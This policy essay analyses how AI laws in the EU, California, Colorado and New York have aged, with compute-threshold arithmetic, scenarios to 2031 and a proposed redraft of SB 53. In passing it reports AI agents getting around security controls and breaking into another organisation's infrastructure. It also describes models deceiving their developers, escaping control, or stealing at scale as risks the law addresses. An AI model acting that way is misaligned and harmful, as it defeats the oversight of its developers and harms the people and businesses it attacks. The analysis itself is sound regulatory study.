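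V3 was also far below the compute threshold. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that comes to

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek V3's training compute was about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's, so neither SB 1047 nor the EU's presumption of systemic risk would have covered it. The law firm Pinsent Masons also discusses DeepSeek's effect on the EU threshold.

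But SB 1047 wouldn't have covered GPT-4 either, which took around 10^25 operations to train. The legislature was aiming at models well beyond GPT-4, so a cheap model that roughly matched existing ones didn't show that the bill had missed its target. The most expensive models continued to grow, and the bill would have kept covering them.

The main problem would have come later, as developers learned to build equally dangerous models below the compute threshold. SB 1047 partly allowed for this by letting a state agency change that threshold from January 2027. But the agency couldn't have changed the $100 million cost threshold, except to adjust it for inflation. If it had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, most models between the old and new thresholds would still have been exempt, because the European Commission estimated that training at that scale cost only tens of millions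 of euros.

Falling prices would have made this worse. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $200 million and the price of computing halves every two years. After four years the same training run costs $50 million, and the law no longer covers it, even though the model is just as capable. A pure compute threshold has the opposite fault, because it gradually covers smaller developers. The combined test would have protected small developers but left a growing gap in safety that the agency had no power to close.

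DeepSeek exposed a weakness in SB 1047 but did not make it obsolete by early 2025. The legislature would have needed to amend the bill within a few years.

### Colorado's law

In May 2024, Colorado became the first American state to enact a comprehensive AI law. Like the EU AI Act, the law regulated "high-risk" systems. It required the developers of these systems and the companies that used them to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination in important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. Those companies also had to assess the systems' impact and run a programme to manage the risks.

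Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked the legislature to revise it before it took effect in February 2026, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts. Legislators couldn't agree on a revision in their 2025 session, and in a special session that August they only postponed the law until June 30, 2026. The governor's office, the attorney general and legislators then joined a working group to find a compromise.

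In the meantime, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court. Enterprise DNA, a business website, reports that a magistrate judge halted enforcement on April 27, 2026 and that the US Department of Justice joined the case against the law. On May 14 Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 law before it could take effect.

Colorado's new law requires companies to tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, and gives those people certain rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It drops the earlier act's duty of care against discrimination, impact assessments and risk programmes. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's case delays it. The attorney general must also write rules before enforcement can begin, and in May the court's order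 was delaying that, according to LawFuel, a legal news site.

Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the state's retreat to scrutiny from the federal government and the governor. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that technology companies had also warned about costs and said that businesses might avoid the state. The main cause was political pressure, some of it federal, and the objections had little to do with advances in AI between 2024 and 2026.

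New technology could still make Colorado's replacement law outdated. The law limits a developer's liability to the uses it intended, advertised or agreed to in a contract, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). This limit is easy to apply to tenant-screening software. But the developer of a general-purpose agent might advertise it for "office work", and a court would have to decide whether that includes rejecting someone's loan application.

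### The causes compared

The table gives the most likely main cause of each change. Some of these attributions are debatable, since most changes had more than one cause.

| Date | What changed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | EU governments agree to cover some general-purpose AI | Technology |
| December 2023 | The EU adds a chapter on general-purpose models | Technology |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Politics |
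| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the executive order | Politics |
| August 2025 | Colorado postpones its law | Politics |
| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its law before it takes effect | Politics |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones its high-risk rules | Capacity |
| July 2026 | The EU bans AI for non-consensual sexual images | Technology |

The kind of change is more informative than the totals, which depend on how the rows are split or merged. Legislators added or widened rules when technology was the main cause, while governments blocked, delayed, narrowed or removed rules when the main cause was politics or weak capacity. No government in the table abandoned a rule because AI had made it pointless.

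### What different fates and similar repairs can show

Legislators in Brussels, Washington and Denver had access to the same AI models. If a rule survives in one place and fails in another, a change in AI that affected both can't by itself explain the difference. The cause is more likely something that differed between them, such as their institutions. But if governments with very different institutions repair their rules in similar ways soon after the same technical event, technology is the more likely cause. John Stuart Mill described these two kinds of inference in the nineteenth century as the methods of difference and agreement.

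The United States and the EU both adopted compute thresholds in late 2023, and both let an executive body update them. The American threshold was gone by January 2025, while the European one was still in force at the end of July 2026. Legal procedure is a more likely cause than faster AI progress. A president can revoke an executive order alone, while repealing part of the AI Act takes the full legislative procedure. If faster progress had been the cause, the European threshold should have failed first because it was lower.

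The response to generative AI is the best example of governments revising their AI rules in similar ways. In 2023 China adopted interim measures on generative AI, the White House issued its executive order on AI, and the EU negotiated a new chapter of its AI Act on general-purpose models. These governments have little in common, so the similarity most likely comes from the technology they were all reacting to.

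But similar repairs can also result from governments copying one another. California used the same 10^26 threshold as the executive order, and the EU agreed on its threshold less than six weeks after the order. The three compute thresholds are therefore weaker evidence than three independent choices would be.

Laws with the same design may also run into the same problems. Colorado and the EU both regulated "high-risk" systems, gave separate duties to developers and users, and postponed the rules before they applied. The delays look like the result of a common technical problem, but they could equally come from a design that is expensive to comply with. They could also reflect a shared political mood, since many governments became more worried about competitiveness and less keen on regulation in 2025.

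The same new model can create different political pressures in different countries because its economic effects differ. Most of the leading developers are American, while France and Germany have smaller ones that they want to help. Technology had changed which developers the threshold covered, and France and Germany asked for a higher one for political reasons.

Comparing rules within a single law avoids some of these problems, because the institutions are the same for each rule. In the AI Act, the 2021 duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine survived almost unchanged, while the scheme based on intended purpose needed a new chapter before the law was finished. The difference probably came from how well each rule fitted the new technology. This is some of the best evidence that technology and drafting matter, and a comparison between countries would not have shown it.

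### When official reasons don't fit

The EU said it postponed its high-risk rules because technical standards were late. That is a good reason for the delay, but it can't explain why the EU weakened the duty to train staff, which needed no technical standard. Pressure to reduce costs for business must also have played a part.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it focused on the largest models, but a year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations. That objection therefore can't have been decisive on its own. How much SB 1047 required of developers, and the opposition to those requirements, probably mattered more, although SB 53 also followed an expert report he had requested.

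Timing also makes the record misleading. A veto or postponement can stop a rule before it takes effect, but a rule usually has to be in force for some time before technology makes it obsolete. Colorado's 2024 law, for example, was stopped before technology could make it obsolete. A five-year record will therefore overrepresent political failures, and some rules that look sound now may be out of date by 2031.

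There are also very few cases, and they come from the EU, two American states and one federal order. The American cases aren't independent of one another, because the federal government that revoked the order also joined the lawsuit against Colorado's law.

### Which views the cases support

The new chapter in the AI Act mainly supports the warning that a law's organising idea can fail even if its wording names no technology. It is less encouraging for adaptive regulation, because the 2021 proposal included powers of revision, but the legislature still had to add the chapter itself. The unchanged threshold of 10^25 also suggests that a power to revise may go unused if the law doesn't specify what should trigger a revision and in which direction.

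The postponement of the EU's high-risk rules supports the case for institutional capacity, especially Winter and Bullock's advice to build it first. The EU wrote detailed duties and then found that the standards and authorities those duties depended on weren't ready. But without a deadline, preparation might have been even slower, since the approaching start date put pressure on everyone involved.

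The executive order is the strongest case for putting AI rules in statute. It had an up-to-date threshold, a light burden and a duty to revise, but a new president still revoked it. This suggests that a rule's legal form can matter more than how well it is drafted. A statute would have been harder to remove, although Colorado's experience shows that a statute can also fail when the governor who signed it has doubts.

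Critics of early regulation can also cite Colorado, which acted first and spent the next two years undoing much of its law. Their argument is weaker because the law didn't take effect, so there is no evidence of whether the costs they predicted were real. People who prefer to wait can point to SB 1047's fixed cost test, which would have become outdated. People who want laws to include a way to revise them can reply that the legislature only needed to let the agency change that figure too.

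### Cases that could settle more of the question

The EU's new deadline of 2 December 2027 should help show what makes AI rules hard to put into practice. If the standards are ready and the authorities have staff, but the EU postpones the rules again, the cause will be politics. If the standards are late again despite two more years and plenty of attention, that will raise the question of whether anyone can write them for systems that change so quickly. If the rules start on time but regulators can't decide which of them apply to an agent with many uses, the main problem will be the technology.

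Studying more American states would help to separate the effects of a law's design from those of local politics. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's in March 2025. Texas narrowed a broad bill before passing it that year. Researchers could compare hiring and lending in these states from 2027, when Colorado's replacement law is due to take effect. South Korea, whose AI law took effect in January 2026, would be a useful case from outside the American and European debates.

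The cleanest test would be a rule that keeps its political support, has enough staff to enforce it, and stays in force for several years. The EU's chapter on general-purpose models comes closest. The Digital Omnibus did not change the chapter's main duties, and the AI Office has more specialists than most regulators. If by 2029 the chapter no longer covers the models that worry the office's own experts, the most likely causes will be the speed of the technology and the way legislators wrote the rule.

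## One law carried forward from 2026 to 2031

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a good law to test against the next five years because it is short, it took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The legislators who wrote it also expected it to become outdated. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text from a database of AI laws, includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

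SB 53 is mainly meant to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting the law into practice, explains that SB 53 should give policymakers more evidence about AI's risks before they write stricter rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had recommended this approach. SB 53 will therefore still serve its purpose in December 2031 if officials and the public learn about serious dangers from advanced AI early enough to act.

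### What the law requires

The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Any further training the developer does on the model counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Large developers have most of the duties. Each must publish, follow and annually review a safety framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it uses, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime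 without human supervision, or escapes control.

When any frontier developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must add a summary of their risk assessments. They also send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a confidential summary of any risk assessments for models they use internally. These confidential summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses.

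All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of incident count:

- theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that leads to death or injury
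- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people in the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of the publishing and reporting rules, but only from large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that illegally hides an incident faces no penalty under the law.

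By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of who is covered, but only the legislature can change them. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators had already dropped provisions to satisfy opponents, including independent audits starting in 2030 and a power for the attorney general to make adjustments by regulation. They had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million.

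### How New York's RAISE Act differs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the act has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. But developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million each.

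The larger difference is that a new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the RAISE Act, according to the final text from the New York State Senate. The office can write rules and require more reporting. Large developers pay its costs in proportion to their share, and they need its agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. The act has no section on whistleblowers.

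Illinois has gone further than both states by requiring independent audits of large developers, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

### Where SB 53 stands in December 2026

SB 53 remains in force, and Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law that would replace it. But under its own text, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, which is called pre-emption. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that in June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Nobody has formally introduced that draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

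In July a bipartisan group introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins on January 3. Democrats will then control both chambers, which could bring a federal standard (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

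Pre-emption could still serve SB 53's purpose, because a federal law with audits could produce better information. A ban on state laws without an adequate federal replacement would be worse. If Congress suspended SB 53 from 2027 to 2030, the law would come back with definitions written in 2025, and the officials who had learned to apply it might have left. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," says Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes the three-year provision, as quoted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

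California may also change the law itself. On December 7, legislators introduced AB 1, which would build on SB 53, and SB 27, which would limit the computing power companies can use for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports both and writes that a bill like SB 27 would have been politically unthinkable a year earlier.

### Two ways for the threshold to age

The compute threshold could be meant to cover every model as dangerous as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, then in December 2031 the same ability would take

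10^26 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^23 operations.

This is about an eighth of what DeepSeek used to train V3. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed in 2024, the computing would cost roughly $700,000, which a university department could afford. Neither of SB 53's thresholds would cover the model. A developer that stopped just short of 10^26 operations in 2031 could have a model as capable as one trained with 2.4 × 10^28 operations using today's methods.

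These figures are rough. Efficiency may improve more for some abilities than for others, and a technique that saves a lot of computing in a huge training run may save less in a small one. AI is also already speeding up AI research, so the threefold rate could be too low.

The threshold could instead be meant to single out the most advanced models. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they will be 4^5, or 1,024, times as large in 2031, and the threshold would have to rise with them:

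| December | Threshold that covers the same ability | Threshold that keeps pace with the largest training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |
| 2030 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^28 |
| 2031 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^29 |

By 2031 the two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 250,000, so no single number could serve both purposes. SB 53 is clearer than the EU AI Act about which purpose its threshold should serve. The Department of Technology has to recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier", so it should normally recommend a higher number. But the more closely the definitions follow the frontier, the more models as dangerous as today's best will fall outside the law.

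If nobody changes the threshold, it will also cover many more developers. A developer that trains with 10^23 operations today and quadruples that each year would just cross 10^26 in 2031. Cheaper computing has a smaller effect. If the price of computing halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 5.7 times as much after five years, so a developer that can afford about 1.8 × 10^25 operations now would cross the threshold without spending more.

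According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, warned that its threshold could end up covering routine models while missing small, efficient ones with worrying abilities. SB 53's revenue test reduces the burden of covering routine models, because developers with revenue below $500 million have few duties, but it does nothing to catch the small, efficient models that the threshold misses. Since the three states use nearly identical definitions, their laws will probably go out of date together.

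### Four cases for December 2031

Four scenarios illustrate what could happen to the rest of the law, combining slow or fast AI progress with California institutions that are either maintained or run down. In the slow cases, training efficiency and the size of the largest training runs both grow by half each year. In the fast cases, efficiency triples and the size of the largest runs quadruples each year.

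Institutions count as maintained if the Office of Emergency Services has staff who can understand a risk assessment, the attorney general can afford to take a large company to court, and the legislature acts on the yearly recommendations. If institutions are run down, reports go unread, recommendations arrive late, and nobody acts on them. All four cases assume that SB 53 keeps its present text and that Congress leaves it in force. They are not forecasts, and the judgments in the table don't depend on which case is most likely.

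| Clause | Slow, maintained | Slow, run down | Fast, maintained | Fast, run down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Cover roughly the right developers | Cover roughly the right developers | Miss efficient models, even with yearly updates | Miss more models every year |
| Frameworks and transparency reports | Useful and enforceable | Useful, but hardly enforced | Useful, but say too little about unreleased models | Companies can weaken them with little resistance |
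| Summaries on internal use | Add a little to public reports | Nobody reads them | Best early warning the state has | Nobody reads them |
| Incident reports | Few, but mostly soon enough | Few, and nobody follows up | Too slow, and miss serious events | Too slow, with no follow-up |
| Whistleblower protection | Works for a small group | Works mainly through the courts | Works for a shrinking group | May be the main source of information |
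| Penalties | Small but credible | Rarely used | Tiny compared with revenue | No real deterrent |
| Yearly recommendations | Little to change | Little lost | Essential | Late or ignored |

If progress is slow, the thresholds keep working whether or not officials do their jobs. An ability that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would still take about 1.3 × 10^25 in 2031. Training at about that scale is expensive, so few developers could build such a model unnoticed.

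If progress is fast, even a diligent legislature would be late. If the department recommends a change on January 1, 2029 and the legislature passes it that year, it would normally take effect on January 1, 2030. In the meantime, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen by another factor of three. The revenue test has a delay too, so a company that earned $50 million in 2030 and $3 billion in 2031 wouldn't count as large until 2032.

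The rules on frameworks should age better, because they name no particular test or kind of AI. A company can rewrite its framework for systems nobody had thought of in 2025. For this reason, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that required transparency is the right starting point when technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

But the attorney general can punish a company only for breaking its promises, not for making weak ones. If California's institutions were weakened, outside researchers could still compare each version of a framework with the last and complain about what had been removed. Under fast progress and strong competition, companies might decide to put up with the complaints.

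The summaries on internal use depend far more on the state. They are confidential, so if the Office of Emergency Services doesn't read them, hardly anyone outside the company will. They matter most when progress is fast and companies use their best models for months before releasing them. If the length of the tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four months, it grows by almost 70 per cent between one quarterly summary and the next. An official who noticed such a jump could warn the governor before the public had heard of the model.

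The incident rules are flawed in every case because three of the four kinds of incident require serious harm to have already happened. If spies copied the parameters of the most capable model and nobody got hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report it as a critical safety incident. A lawyer quoted by Newsweek describes an incident in 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents got around security controls and compromised another organisation's infrastructure. Under SB 53, the developer would have to report an incident like that only if it caused catastrophic harm, death or injury, or if the agents deceived their own developer in a sufficiently dangerous way.

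The first yearly summary of incidents is due in January 2027. It could list very few, even though models have already broken into external databases, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note. Faster AI progress would make this gap in the record more dangerous and the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents harder to defend.

Whistleblower protection depends less on state agencies than any other clause, because employees can go to court themselves. An employee who suffers retaliation only has to show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The main weakness is that late amendments narrowed which employees are protected, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Employees who don't work on safety can still use California's general law to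 report violations, but that helps less when a danger breaks no law. Fast progress could shrink the protected group further, because a company that now needs fifty safety testers might need five if AI agents take over most of the testing.

The penalty was small from the start. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, and one with $50 billion does so in about ten minutes. A lawsuit from the state would still be embarrassing, so the penalty may deter companies as long as they think the attorney general, the only one who can sue for it, will do so.

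### Changes that the four cases leave out

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a company that uses its best model only for its own AI research doesn't have to publish one. A large company must still send the state the confidential summaries, but the law measures size by revenue. A laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing doesn't have to send them unless an affiliate's revenue counts. It could be among the most advanced developers in the world and have almost the same duties as a start-up.

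Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. Suppose someone uses 10^22 operations to remove the safeguards from a model that took 10^27 to train. SB 53 seems to count people as frontier developers only if they have used more than 10^26 operations themselves, so the person who made the model dangerous would have no duties under the law. The original developer would have to publish a transparency report when it released the model, but not one on the modified version.

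Large numbers of agents can also do great damage through many smaller incidents. If 10,000 agents each stole $200,000 from a different business, the total loss would be $2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 10,000 separate incidents, each far below the $1 billion threshold. Agents from different companies might also cause harm through their interactions, which no single company's risk assessment would be likely to cover.

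State laws can be worded to cover developers abroad, but they are hard to enforce against them. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer has no geographical limit, but California would struggle to collect a fine from a laboratory with no office, staff or customers there. New York would have the same difficulty enforcing the RAISE Act, which covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A state can pressure a foreign company that wants American customers, but it has little power over one that only posts its models online.

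### What depends on technology and what on institutions

The thresholds depend most on the pace of technology. They work in both slow cases and fail in both fast ones. The definition of an incident also depends more on technology than on who applies it, because even a skilled official can't demand a report that the law doesn't require.

The confidential summaries and the penalties depend most on institutions. However fast AI advances, a summary is useless if nobody reads it, and companies have little reason to fear a penalty that nobody seeks. The frameworks depend on institutions to a moderate degree, because their wording can survive almost any technical change but someone has to notice when companies weaken their promises.

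The two causes also interact. The yearly recommendations matter little if progress is slow, because there is little to update. If progress is fast, they are the law's only way to keep its coverage right, and they work only if the department makes them and the legislature acts on them. So good institutions matter most for SB 53 when technology changes fastest, though even then they can't fully make up for the threshold's shortcomings.

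Several state laws provide some insurance. If California stopped reading its reports, New York's office could still read the ones it receives, and companies can't easily cut that office's budget because they are required to fund it. But a second office can't help with a dangerous model that neither law covers.

### A redraft

These changes would repair the main weaknesses while keeping the structure of the law:

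| Change | Weakness it repairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let the Department of Technology move the compute threshold once a year, between 10^26 and 10^29 | The legislature is too slow to keep up with the frontier | Less certainty for companies planning long training runs |
| Let it designate models below the threshold that match covered ones in tests of dangerous abilities | Efficient models escape the law | The state needs skilled testers, and developers may not know before training whether the law will apply |
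| Count a developer as large if it has $500 million in yearly revenue or spends that much on computing | Rich laboratories with no sales escape most duties | Companies must disclose their spending, and some start-ups gain new duties |
| Require reports within 72 hours of any theft of parameters or any serious break-in by an AI agent, even if nobody is hurt | Officials hear only about disasters | Many more reports, some of them wrong or trivial |
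| Require a confidential report before a large developer starts using a new frontier model extensively | Quarterly summaries can come too late | Some delay to research, and a more tempting target for spies |
| Protect all employees and contractors who report serious danger | Too few people can safely speak up | More mistaken reports and a greater risk of leaked secrets |
| Require independent audits, and raise the maximum penalty to 1 per cent of yearly revenue | Companies can make weak promises or treat fines as a minor expense | Auditors' fees, and more disputes in court |
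| Charge large developers a fee that pays for the staff who read the reports | A budget cut could leave the law unenforced | An added expense for companies, and a regulator that depends on the industry's size |

The fee would be small. An office of 30 specialists costing $300,000 each would need $9 million a year, or $1.5 million from each of six companies. If progress is slow, the law would need fewer staff than that, and the unnecessary spending would be a few million dollars a year.

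Higher penalties should come with audits. Since SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their own promises, a larger fine alone would encourage them to promise less. An auditor with the power to judge whether a company's framework is adequate would make that harder.

Audits have problems too. At the Washington event that Keith covered, Fiefia worried about conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said legislators must first define what an audit would measure. California has begun working on this. Two laws it passed in 2026 set up a state-recognised framework for AI auditing, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

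The power to move the threshold would need limits like those on other delegated powers, so the redraft gives a range and a purpose. The department should also keep making its yearly recommendations if Congress suspends the rest of the law. These recommendations place no duty on developers, and they would let California bring back an up-to-date law when the suspension ended. If the suspension became permanent, the state would have wasted the money spent on a short report each year.

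The hardest weakness to repair follows from the threefold rate. If a model as capable as today's best costs $700,000 to train in 2031, thousands of organisations around the world could build one. The department could designate a few such models, but it couldn't test them all, and many of their developers would be outside California's jurisdiction. Supervising developers can give the state several years of warning about what the most advanced models can do. California would have to use those years to prepare hospitals, banks and power companies for a time when many people have similar models.
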